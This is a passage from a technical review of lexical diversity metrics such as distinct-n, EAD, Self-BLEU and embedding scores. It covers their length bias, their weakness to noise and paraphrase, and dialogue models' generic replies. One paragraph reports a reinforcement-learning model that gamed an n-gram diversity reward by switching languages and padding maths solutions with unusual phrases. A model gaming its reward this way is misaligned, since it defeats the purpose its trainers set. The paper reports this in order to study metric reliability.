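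Ten systems are too few to establish gains of this size. A Pearson correlation of 0.70 across ten points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.92. The correlations also depend heavily on one system, AdaLab, a training method that adjusts how confident the model's word predictions should be. It had the highest human rating and the highest scores on both datasets. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published averages drop to 0.34 for distinct-1 and 0.40 for EAD on DailyDialog, and to 0.37 and 0.45 on OpenSubtitles. EAD still correlates better, but neither score is then a good guide to how people rated the other nine systems.

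EAD may also lead on DailyDialog for a reason other than measuring diversity better. The average length of a system's replies alone has a correlation of 0.62 with the DailyDialog ratings, nearly as high as distinct-1's. EAD penalises length less than distinct-1 does, so it would gain from this correlation whatever its cause. On OpenSubtitles, average length is unrelated to the ratings, but the ten systems' replies there averaged between 8.1 and 9.2 words, so correcting for length makes little difference.

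The rating instructions also favoured EAD. Workers were told that a set with more unique words is more diverse, but that they should not score by counting distinct words, because it is harder to add a new word to a longer sentence. They were to judge whether a sentence was "really diverse" for its length, which is close to a plain description of EAD. The study therefore shows that EAD agrees fairly well with people who are trying to judge variety of wording while allowing for length. It can't show that people given no such definition would agree with EAD, or that they would find the higher-scoring replies less generic.

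### Comparing scores at equal length

The most dependable correction is Mann's, which compares samples with the same number of words. For dialogue systems, the samples should also contain the same number of replies, to the same messages. A researcher can draw whole replies at random from each system until every sample reaches the same word count, and average the score over many draws. Repeating this at several lengths can show whether the ranking changes with length. Bestgen quotes the ecologist Hurlbert, who noted in 1971 that one collection can have more species than another at a small sample size and fewer at a larger one. Srivastava's self-trained models showed the same reversal for words.

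Recent papers vary in how well they follow this rule. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared human and model continuations of the same passages. The human texts clustered around 479 words, but the model texts varied much more in length. The researchers' main measure, how far a program can compress a text, also depends on length, so they kept only documents of 466 to 489 words for their main comparison.

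*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares human and model collections of about eight million words each and finds higher ratios in the human text for single words and for phrases of two to four words. It also includes a few much smaller literary works and attributes their higher ratios to their size. Samuel Beckett's *Lessness* is an exception. It has the lowest ratios of all, so its repetition must outweigh the usual advantage of a short text.

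Unequal lengths don't always undermine a result. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the model texts averaged 466 words and the human texts 273, which should lower the models' type-token ratio. The averages still give a ratio of about 0.54 for the models and 0.48 for the humans, and the paper's moving-average ratio is also higher for the models. The difference in length probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

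Length is a bigger concern when the shorter texts have the higher score. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) calculates a plain ratio for each document and concludes that language models favour variety over repetition. If the model documents were shorter than the human ones, length would explain some of that variety. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), on detecting machine-written Hindi, also uses the plain ratio and warns about samples of very different lengths. The warning is correct, but readers still have to work out how much of any difference to discount.

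*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports MATTR, MTLD, root type-token ratio and Maas. The last two are among the arithmetical corrections for length that failed Bestgen's test, so MATTR and MTLD deserve more weight if the four disagree. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses MTLD with the usual threshold of 0.72.

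EAD is also used outside dialogue. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "robust, length-independent", although its scores fell with length on Twitter in the original test. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) applies it to word pairs, alongside a moving-average ratio.

When EAD is applied to pairs and longer n-grams, V should be the number of possible n-grams. A vocabulary of 30,522 words allows about 930 million different pairs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) applies the formula to sequences of one to five tokens, always with V set to the number of single tokens, then averages the results and clips the score to the range from 0 to 1. With V at 30,522, an output of 100,000 pairs would score 1.36 if 40,000 of them were different and 1.70 if 50,000 were, and clipping would turn both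 scores into 1. The wrong V matters much less in sets of a few thousand tokens, but there the formula also corrects very little for length.

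## How noise and paraphrase mislead the score

A system can get a high distinct-n score by writing nonsense, which repeats itself less than ordinary language does, or by giving the same answer in many different wordings. Correcting the score for length fixes neither problem.

The results that introduced the score already gave reason for caution, because two older systems outscored the best neural model. Li and colleagues compared their neural models on Twitter messages with two systems that treated replying as a kind of translation, building a reply from fragments they had learned to pair with fragments of a message. The plain version scored 0.098 on distinct-1 and 0.351 on distinct-2. A second version, which used neural networks to rerank the candidates, scored highest, at 0.101 and 0.358. Li and colleagues' own best model on this data scored 0.051 and 0.270. It chose replies by maximum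 mutual information (MMI), which favours replies tied to the given message over replies that are common everywhere.

Human judges nevertheless preferred the MMI model to both translation systems. Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 messages, and the MMI model's average margin was 0.29 over the plain translation system and 0.28 over the reranked one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.32 in both cases. The judges were told to prefer replies specific to the message over generic ones, so a taste for safe answers can't explain the result. The MMI model's margin over the ordinary likelihood-trained model, which scored only 0.023 on distinct-1, was smaller, at 0.11. People may therefore have liked the most repetitive system better than the two most varied ones, though the judges never compared them directly. Li and colleagues don't explain what was wrong with the translated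 replies, so noise is only a likely cause.

### Random and shuffled words

The expected-types formula assumes that words are drawn at random, which produces only noise. Yet 10,000 words drawn this way have a distinct-1 score of 0.85, far above the 0.33 of Mann's freshmen at 2,800 words. Their distinct-2 score is almost exactly 1, because there are so many possible pairs that in roughly nineteen samples out of twenty no pair would occur twice. EAD doesn't detect this noise, because its standard is random drawing.

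A language model can score high on distinct-n before it has learned anything. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* tracked OLMo's lexical diversity, the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, using copies its developers published from different stages of training. The score was exceptionally high at the start, when the model was emitting random tokens. It dropped sharply by the first saved copy, after two billion tokens, and then rose gradually for the rest of training. Judged by the early drop alone, the model would seem to be getting worse just as it began to write English.

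Shuffling the words is a milder kind of noise. It raises distinct-2, though not distinct-1, because it separates word pairs that grammar puts together. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains "of" 30 times and "the" 50 times, and "of the" occurs eight times. After a random shuffle, each "of" has about a 5% chance of standing before a "the", so "of the" should occur only once or twice. Most of the pairs that replace it are new to the text. Distinct scores for longer n-grams rise even more, since a whole phrase has to stay intact to count as a repeat.

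Reordering words can also raise distinct-2 when the replies are generic. System A, which answered five messages with "i don't know", scored 0.20 on both distinct-1 and distinct-2. If its five replies were "i don't know", "i know don't", "don't i know", "know i don't" and "don't know i", distinct-1 would still be 0.20, but distinct-2 would triple to 0.60 because the ten word pairs would include six different ones.

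In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, trained the original model again on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations. Their diversity score combines the variety of word pairs, triples and quadruples within each document. Higher values mean more variety, although the formula as printed would give repetitive text the highest score, which doesn't fit the reported values. The table shows the runs that sampled from the model's full probabilities, without cutting off unlikely words.

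| | Human text | Generation 0 | Generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram diversity | 88.8 | 94.9 | 99.8 |
| Perplexity on unseen text (lower is better) | – | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| MAUVE, similarity to human text (out of 100) | 100 | 90.2 | 7.2 |
| Reading-ease score | 50.3 | 40.6 | −10.1 |

GPT-2 became much worse at predicting real text, and its own writing stopped resembling human writing, while its diversity score came close to the maximum. Srivastava's self-trained models also looked more varied in short windows even as their vocabulary shrank over longer ones. The score doesn't always rise, though. At a slightly lower temperature of 0.9, GPT-2's score fell from 87.8 to 25.1 over the nine generations. SmolLM2, a newer small model, barely changed under full sampling, going from 90.8 to 91.6, and its predictions got only a little worse. A rising score can thus accompany a collapse or almost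 no change. Comparison with human text would have given a warning of GPT-2's collapse, because its score started above the human level and kept rising.

### Form and content

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) separates form diversity, or variety in wording, from content diversity, or variety in meaning. It illustrates the difference with two sets of five answers to a speaker who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes of something. The answers in the first set, which include "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", differ in both wording and meaning. The answers in the second set, which include "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", all mean about the same.

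Distinct-n ranks the first set only slightly higher. Over the complete sets, distinct-1 is 0.88 for the first and 0.80 for the second, and distinct-2 is 1.00 and 0.93. The second set scores below 1.00 only because "not", "it", "was" and "anything" each occur twice. Replacing those four repeats with new words could bring both of its scores to 1.00 without adding any information.

Tevet and Berant tested diversity scores in two ways. In the first test, they had a language model write sets of ten texts at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and measured how well each score tracked the temperature. Distinct-n, averaged over n from one to five, did best or tied for best on all three tasks, with rank correlations of 0.76 for story endings, 0.89 for dialogue replies and 0.91 for continuations of a three-word prompt. Human ratings of diversity had correlations of 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79 on the same tasks.

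That result is weaker support for distinct-n than it seems. At a temperature of 0.25, the model ended a story about a fire with "It was a fire" four times out of five. At 1.1 the endings were more varied, but one of them was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Distinct-n counts such a sentence as variety. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its meaning. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* also found that, in story writing, a higher temperature raised lexical diversity but had no consistent effect on diversity of meaning.

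In the second test, crowd workers wrote five replies to the same prompt, making the content as different as possible, then picked one of their replies and rephrased it five times. The test checked whether each score could distinguish the sets with varied content from the sets of paraphrases.

| Rank correlation with content diversity | Story endings | Dialogue replies | Prompt continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
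| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT, an embedding-based score | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding-based score measures how far apart the embeddings of a system's sentences are. Sentence-BERT matched the human ratings more closely than distinct-n did on every task.

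Distinct-n still did better than chance, probably because it is hard to say different things without using different words. Tevet and Berant therefore picked 3,000 sets across which distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity. On the dialogue sets among these, human ratings still had a correlation of 0.70 with content diversity, and the best embedding-based score reached 0.60. Human ratings are also imperfect. In pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant told raters in the main study to ignore quality.

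These tests use several replies to one message, but generic replies are a problem across messages. Han, Kim and Chang (2022) measured diversity across messages in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*. They used embeddings to sort the replies in a training set into 20 groups by meaning, then assigned each system-generated reply to the nearest group. Their score, Sem-Ent, is the entropy of the resulting distribution. It is highest when the replies are spread evenly over the groups and zero when they all fall into one.

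Human raters judged the diversity of replies from eight combinations of model and decoding method. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.35 with distinct-3 and 0.81 with Sem-Ent. The size of the gap is uncertain because, with only eight points, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, roughly −0.47 to 0.85 for distinct-3 and 0.25 to 0.96 for Sem-Ent. An entropy score over three-word sequences, which doesn't measure meaning, reached 0.70. Much of what distinct-3 missed may therefore have been how often each phrase recurred (evenness) rather than what the phrases meant.

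### The CommonGen study

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tests both failures most directly. It uses CommonGen, a task in which a model receives a few everyday words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and writes a sensible sentence containing all of them. Three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B) wrote four sentences for each of the 1,497 groups of words in the test set.

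The researchers then made worse versions of these sets. In some, they replaced one or two of the four sentences with paraphrases of the others, which should lower diversity. In others, they shuffled either the nouns and pronouns within each sentence or all its words. They also asked the models for grammatical sentences that made no sense. The table shows average scores for GPT-4-turbo's sets, with higher scores meaning more variety.

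| Set of four sentences | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU-3 | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary sentences | 93.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 |
| Three sentences, one with a paraphrase | 90.6 | 73.4 | 22.0 |
| Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | 90.9 | 64.2 | 20.0 |
| Two sentences, one with two paraphrases | 89.9 | 63.3 | 17.5 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 90.3 | 81.0 | 42.0 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 98.1 | 89.1 | 28.8 |
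| All words shuffled | 99.9 | 96.8 | 27.6 |

Self-BLEU applies BLEU to pairs of sentences from the same set, using one as the reference for the other. High overlap means low diversity, so the study subtracts the score from its maximum. Like distinct-n, Self-BLEU measures only wording.

Distinct-4 fell only about three points when two of the four sentences became paraphrases, which halved the content, and rose about seven when the words in every sentence were shuffled. Self-BLEU reacted more strongly to paraphrase, but its highest score also went to shuffled words.

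The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the diversity of thousands of pairs of sets, so they could find out which score agreed best with its judgements. When they asked it directly which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second one 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. So they had it rate each set separately from 1 to 5, five times, and averaged the ratings. They also told it not to count nonsense as diversity. On 70 pairs, five trained human annotators agreed with its choices 80.6% of the time on average.

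The next table gives the share of pairs on which each score agreed with GPT-4o, as a range over the three models that wrote the sentences. Guessing would agree half the time. The two sets in a pair were either both intact (ordinary or paraphrased) or both damaged.

| Pairs | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU-3 | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62–69% | 48–53% | 73–81% |
| Intact | 56–62% | 67–74% | 72–80% |
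| Damaged | 66–79% | 28–40% | 70–88% |

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different sentences in a set. For four sentences it is 1 if all are identical and 4 if none resembles another. Like the Rényi entropies, it has an order that sets how much weight rare items get. The table uses order 0.5.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala conclude that scores based on form are reliable for good text and fail on bad text. This holds for self-BLEU but not for Distinct-4, which did worse on intact sentences and much better than self-BLEU on damaged ones. The published averages don't explain why, since both scores ranked the three kinds of damaged set in the same order. Distinct-4 was only slightly better than chance at judging fluent sentences, which are what most systems now write.

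Noise can also mislead the embedding-based scores. Grammatical nonsense lowered Distinct-4 slightly, from 93.0 to 90.3, but raised the embedding distance from 26.8 to 42.0, because absurd sentences are further apart in meaning than sensible ones on the same theme. Shuffling every word left the embedding distance almost unchanged. The Vendi scores for the nonsense sets, 2.59 at order 0.5 and 2.63 at order 1, can't both be right, because a lower order can never give a lower value on the same sets, so it is unclear how well the recommended score resists this kind of noise.

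The 70 pairs that people checked were all intact, so no human confirmed GPT-4o's ratings of the damaged sets. The five annotators also agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On a second task, explaining why a false statement makes no sense, the Vendi score agreed with GPT-4o on 77.4% of pairs, self-BLEU on 77.3% and Distinct-4 on 73.8%, so the advantage of embeddings nearly disappeared. On a third task, writing sentences that relate two given concepts, the figures were 67.2%, 59.7% and 62.2%, respectively.

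### Reading the score beside a quality measure

People who use distinct-n can reasonably reply to much of this that nobody should read the score on its own. Li and colleagues reported it next to BLEU and human judgements, and most papers since then have paired it with some measure of quality. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* argues that diversity is worth measuring only once the text meets a basic standard. The study first checked by hand that every model wrote coherent text. Among those models, higher lexical diversity went with higher scores on automatic quality measures, so variety was not a sign of noise there.

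The need for a second measure is clearest at higher sampling temperatures. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, give an example from a maths problem about the cost of sports gear. The model's most probable number for the price of the cleats is 20, which leads to the correct total of 115. If the sampler draws 30 instead, the total is 105. The wrong solution adds new n-grams just as a second correct solution would.

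Troshin and colleagues avoided crediting such errors by counting distinct n-grams only in correct solutions. They sampled 25 solutions to each problem from Llama 3.1 8B at a range of temperatures and plotted this measure of diversity against accuracy. The usual sampling methods followed much the same curve. Their own method takes the most probable word wherever a small classifier predicts that sampling would cause an error, and above a temperature of 0.5 it was more accurate at the same diversity.

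Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had earlier turned the trade-off into a formula:

$$G = Q + \lambda H$$

Here Q is the average human rating of a system's texts, H is the entropy of the probabilities from which it draws them, and λ sets how much diversity matters for the task. Dialogue calls for a larger λ than translation does. It is therefore better to compare decoding methods at equal diversity, since a developer can make any of them look more varied by turning up a setting. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues used more than 38,000 ratings of GPT-2's continuations and found that all methods did about equally well at high diversity. When quality mattered more, nucleus sampling, which cuts off unlikely words, was best.

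How much quality falls as diversity rises depends on the task and the setting. On a set of commonsense questions, *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) found that every method had a diversity score above 93% at a temperature of 0.5. Raising the temperature further added almost nothing to that score and substantially reduced accuracy. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports that at high temperature, diversity scores rose sharply and quality fell substantially for several methods, including the one it proposes. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), a sampling method had much higher distinct-10 scores than the paper's own search method, but a majority vote over the sampled answers was no more accurate.

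A single overall score for quality and diversity together would hide which of them had failed. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, split one into two parts. They represent a collection of texts as points in an embedding space and find W, the shortest average distance by which one would have to move the points to turn them into a human reference collection, with every topic in the right proportion. They also find a, the average distance from each point to the nearest human topic, and κ, the average distance between two human texts picked at random. Then

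$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-a/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-a)/\kappa}$$

Suppose human replies fall into two equally common topics, one unit apart, so that κ is 0.5. A dull system produces perfect replies on only one topic. Half of its replies would have to move one unit to match the human ones, so W is 0.5, while a is 0. A noisy system covers both topics equally, but each of its replies is 0.5 away from the nearest human topic, so W and a are both 0.5. The overall distance W is the same for both systems, but the dull one scores 1.00 for fidelity and 0.37 for diversity, and the noisy one scores the reverse. Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets for training models, not on dialogue. When they made synthetic maths problems less varied, diversity scores fell but fidelity stayed similar, and models trained on those problems did worse on new ones.

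The defence also depends on how good the quality measure is. Li and colleagues' reranked translation system beat the likelihood-trained neural model on distinct-1, distinct-2 and BLEU (4.44 against 4.31). Human judgements suggested the opposite ranking, since the MMI model beat the translation system by a much larger margin than it beat the likelihood-trained model.

### Paraphrase and systems tuned to the score

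A good quality measure can detect noise, because noisy text is low quality, but it can't detect paraphrase. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" are both good replies, so a system that always says the same thing in different words can score well on both quality and distinct-n.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example of this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained two Llama models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. In this run, the reward depended only on quality. To measure diversity, they took several answers to each prompt and used a classifier to count how many differed in meaning.

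| | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Distinct-4 | Different meanings per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before training | 31.9% | 93.9% | 5.28 |
| 8B model after | 48.7% | 92.8% | 2.08 |
| 70B model before training | 44.6% | 91.7% | 2.95 |
| 70B model after | 73.3% | 94.6% | 2.31 |

The win rate is how often another language model judges the model's answers better than those of a reference system. The smaller model had lost more than half of its different answers, but a reader who saw only the first two columns would conclude that it had improved with almost no loss of diversity and that the larger one had improved on both counts. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the 2015 footnote about "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

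Tuning a system to the score makes it more misleading, and ordinary settings can have the same effect without any training. A repetition penalty, for example, lowers the probability of words a model has already used. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, a mild penalty of 1.05 raised the length-corrected score MTLD to more than four times the human level, and stronger penalties often produced nonsense.

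Li, Zhang and colleagues also deliberately tuned models for distinct n-grams, multiplying the quality reward by the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. On open-ended prompts, the 8B model kept its gains in quality and gave 3.59 different meanings per prompt, compared with 2.08 when the reward covered quality alone and 5.49 when it counted different meanings instead of n-grams. Rewarding distinct n-grams did bring some real variety, but much less than rewarding different meanings.

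On competition maths, the n-gram reward lowered average accuracy to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for the quality reward alone and 26.9% with the reward for different meanings. The model often increased its n-gram reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. The quality measure gave no reward for a wrong answer, but it checked only whether the answer was correct, so the model could fill the rest of its solution with unusual word sequences without being penalised.

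## How strongly trained dialogue models prefer generic replies

A dialogue model may give generic replies very often even if it scores them only slightly above the alternatives. Greedy search and beam search look for the top-scoring reply, so if "I don't know" scores slightly higher than a specific reply for every message, the user sees it every time.

### How often stock replies come out

When Li and colleagues tested their likelihood-trained model on about 2,000 messages from film scripts, four stock sentences made up 32% of its replies: "I don't know what you are talking about", "Oh my god", "I don't know" and "I don't think that is a good idea". In the film subtitles used to train the model, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know".

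The 32% and 0.45% figures count different things, so their ratio of about 70 doesn't show how much more often the model gives generic replies than people do. The 32% covers four sentences and the 0.45% only one phrase, which exaggerates the contrast. On the other hand, the 0.45% includes longer sentences such as "I don't know where he lives", which aren't generic. It also comes from subtitle lines of every kind, whereas the 32% are replies to messages of 6 to 18 words. A fair comparison would use the human replies in the same test scripts, but Li and colleagues give no count for those.

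The share of generic replies is probably higher than 32%, because the model also uses stock phrases other than the four sentences. Li and colleagues published ten randomly chosen replies from this model. Six match one of the four sentences, and two others are "I mean, I don't know." and "Come on, come on". The rate also depends on the message. The Twitter version of the model answered "How are you doing?" with "I'm good, thanks.", but it gave stock replies as messages became more complex. When a user mentioned a song at their parents' wedding, it replied "I have no idea what you're talking about".

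He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, trained a small network on each of three datasets and generated replies with greedy search. They then found the most common human reply in each test set and the model's most common reply to the same messages, and calculated what share of its own set of replies each made up.

| Dataset | Most common human reply | Most common model reply |
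|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles (films) | 0.47% | 20% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 10.0% | 37.4% |
| Ubuntu (technical support chat) | 1.1% | 4.4% |

On film subtitles, the model's most common reply came up more than 40 times as often as the most common human reply. On the other two datasets, it came up about four times as often. People on the telephone also repeat themselves often, probably because many of their turns are acknowledgements such as "uh-huh".

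He and Glass also published the model's replies to 14 consecutive turns from a Switchboard call about breeding a cat. The model answered "i don't know" to six of them, "uh-huh" to three and "i think that's a good idea" to three. It replied "he's a good actor" to the remark that the cat is quite attractive.

The share of the top reply doesn't count near-copies, so the Ubuntu model looks better in the table than it was. Many of its replies share a stock opening, such as "i'm not sure" or "i have a", but end differently. The entropy of its word pairs was 5.33, against 10.09 for the human replies, a gap nearly as wide as the one on film subtitles (4.22 against 9.66). He and Glass also report that beam search made their models far more repetitive than greedy search did, because it favoured very short replies, often a single word.

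Counts of exact sentences can also overcount the problem because they include apt uses of "I don't know", so a model's rate should be compared with the human rate rather than with zero. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, list five human exchanges from DailyDialog in which the reply is a version of "I don't know". In one, somebody asks the way to the airport and the other person answers "No, sorry. I don't know."

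### Distinct-n scores for people and models

To count stock sentences, a researcher must choose which ones to count or look only at the most common one. Distinct-n avoids this choice, and three papers report it for both human and model replies to the same messages. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, and Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, trained ordinary dialogue models from scratch using the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained GPT-2 further on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. The table gives scores for their 345-million-parameter version without beam search.

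| Test messages | Source | Distinct-1, human | Distinct-1, model | Distinct-2, human | Distinct-2, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Wang and colleagues | 6.6% | 1.7% | 37.7% | 9.4% |
| OpenSubtitles | Wang and colleagues | 8.6% | 2.6% | 43.2% | 9.9% |
| DailyDialog | Csaky and colleagues | 4.9% | 2.9% | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Film scripts (Cornell) | Csaky and colleagues | 4.0% | 0.05% | 31% | 0.1% |
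| Twitter | Csaky and colleagues | 8.1% | 0.2% | 53% | 0.6% |
| Reddit | Zhang and colleagues | 14.5% | 6.8% | 63.0% | 26.3% |

The human replies score higher in every row, but the gap varies greatly. On the Cornell film scripts, only about one in a thousand of the model's word pairs was distinct, so it must have given nearly the same reply to almost everything.

Only figures within a row are comparable, because the test sets differ in size. The setup matters even on the same dataset, as people score 6.6% in one DailyDialog row and 4.9% in the other. Ordinary models on DailyDialog vary proportionally more, with a distinct-1 score of 0.9% in Li, Feng and colleagues' tests and 2.4% in Khayrallah and Sedoc's. Still, the highest of the four model scores is well below the lower of the two human scores.

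Reply length affects these gaps too. In Csaky and colleagues' tests on DailyDialog and the film scripts, people wrote 13 to 14 words per reply and the models 8 to 9, so the gap would have been larger at equal lengths. On Twitter, the model wrote more than people did (20.6 words against 14.0), which lowers its score somewhat but can't explain a human score almost 40 times as high. Reddit gives the cleanest comparison because the lengths were similar, at 13.1 words for people and 12.2 for the model. Over about 6,000 messages, that works out to roughly 11,400 different words from people and 5,000 from the model.

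The human replies in the Reddit comparison also came from thousands of people with different interests and habits. One person answering all 6,000 messages would probably score lower, so the human score is a demanding target for a single model.

On Reddit, human judges saw a much smaller difference between the model's replies and human ones than their distinct-n scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues showed the judges pairs of replies to 2,000 messages. Asked which was more informative, the judges chose the human reply 51% of the time and the model's 45%, with the rest ties. On relevance the split was 47% to 45%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the human replies were idiosyncratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges didn't know. Beam search nearly doubled the model's distinct-2, to 48.7%, but the judges more often found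 the replies generated without it more informative, by 54% to 40%. A model's distance from the human distinct-n score is therefore a poor guide to how dull people find its replies, at least once they are as fluent as DialoGPT's.

### How far below generic replies the specific ones rank

The candidate lists that Li and colleagues published, scored by average log-probability per token, give a first indication of how close the specific replies came to being chosen. The figures above don't measure this.

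| Message | Top reply | Score | A specific reply | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 | 0.85 |
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | My name is Robert. | −1.55 | 0.64 |
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | −0.86 | I'm going home. | −1.09 | 0.23 |

"I don't know." ranks first for all three questions, but by very different margins. If the logarithms are natural, its typical token is 2.3 times as probable as a typical token of "Twenty-five." but only 1.3 times as probable as one of "I'm going home." The third list is also less uniformly dull than the other two. "Nothing." is third at −1.06, and "I'm talking to you." is close behind at −1.10.

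Averaging over tokens exaggerates the generic reply's advantage on the age question. If the full stop and the end symbol each count as a token, "I don't know." has five tokens and a total probability of about 0.019, while "Twenty-five." has three and a probability of about 0.007. The generic reply is only 2.6 times as probable, although the gap between their averages is the largest in the table. On the name question, the same calculation makes "I don't know." more than 100 times as probable as "My name is Robert." A short, specific answer gets a poor average because nearly all its uncertainty falls on one word, here the number, and it has few predictable words to offset it.

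Three questions with hand-picked alternatives can't show how a model scores replies in general. A systematic test needs thousands of messages and a rule for choosing the specific reply.

### Relative Utterance Quantity

Khayrallah and Sedoc devised such a test and called it Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ), after Grice's maxim of quantity. For each message, the test compares the model's score for the reply that a person actually gave with its score for "I don't know." The RUQ score is the share of messages on which the human reply wins:

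$$\text{RUQ} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s(\text{human reply}_i \mid \text{message}_i) > s(\text{"I don't know."} \mid \text{message}_i)\,\big]$$

Here s is the average log-probability per token, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If the human reply to "How old are you?" had been "Twenty-five", Li and colleagues' model would have scored 0 on that message.

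The test doesn't involve decoding, so it measures the model's probabilities directly. Researchers can run it on the training data, where it is most revealing because likelihood training raises the probability of those same human replies. A model that still scores "I don't know." higher than the human reply has learned the generic reply better than its own training examples.

Khayrallah and Sedoc trained Transformers on DailyDialog, about 80,000 turns of practice conversation for learners of English, using settings borrowed from machine translation. They then searched for better settings and chose the model whose output overlapped most with human reference replies, a criterion that doesn't specifically measure "I don't know" replies. They repeated both steps on data filtered with Csaky and colleagues' method, which removes replies that fit many messages. The table also includes distinct-2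 and the average ratings, from 1 to 5, that crowd workers gave to replies to 100 messages.

| | RUQ, training data | RUQ, unseen data | Distinct-2 | Coherence | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.5% | 12.2% | 10.3% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Tuned | 95.3% | 35.7% | 18.0% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data, baseline | 37.9% | 15.5% | 10.7% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 89.2% | 30.7% | 18.3% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
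| Human replies | – | – | – | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The baseline scored "I don't know." above the human reply for 71.5% of the messages it had trained on. This is strong evidence that the preference lay in the model's probabilities, not just in the search for a top reply. Filtering the data helped a little, but "I don't know." still scored higher for 62.1% of the remaining training messages.

Tuning cut that figure to 4.7% on the full data. The search covered word-piece vocabulary size, learning rate, dropout and label smoothing. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which makes memorising harder. Label smoothing gives part of the training target to words other than the one the person used, so that the model doesn't put too much probability on a single word. The best model on the full data kept the baseline's vocabulary size and learning rate, but its main dropout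 rate fell from 0.4 to zero, a second dropout rate halved to 0.1, and label smoothing rose from 0.2 to 0.4.

Both models were trained to predict the next word of human replies, with some smoothing. A model trained that way doesn't necessarily rank "I don't know." above its own training examples, and the baseline failed to learn those examples at least partly because of its settings. Khayrallah and Sedoc didn't test the final changes separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from removing dropout and how much from smoothing.

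Tuning nearly removed the preference for "I don't know." on messages the model had seen in training, but only weakened it on new ones. On those, "I don't know." still beat the human reply 64.3% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the baseline. Without its main dropout, the tuned model could memorise more freely, which may largely explain the 95.3% on messages it had seen.

The test on unseen messages is also harsh. A person's reply may contain a name or a plan that can't be predicted from the message, and its score will be low even if the model ranks some other specific reply first. So when a person's reply scores below a generic one, the model wouldn't necessarily have said "I don't know."

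Csaky and colleagues found a similar effect from longer training. Their DailyDialog model predicted unseen data best after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, when its distinct-2 score was 14.9%. They kept training it for 150 passes through the data, long after its predictions of unseen replies had begun to worsen, and distinct-2 rose to 29.7%, not far from the human 36.2%. They suspect this is partly because many messages appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can repeat human replies it has memorised. They also note that overtrained models sometimes give replies that are too specific and don't fit the message.

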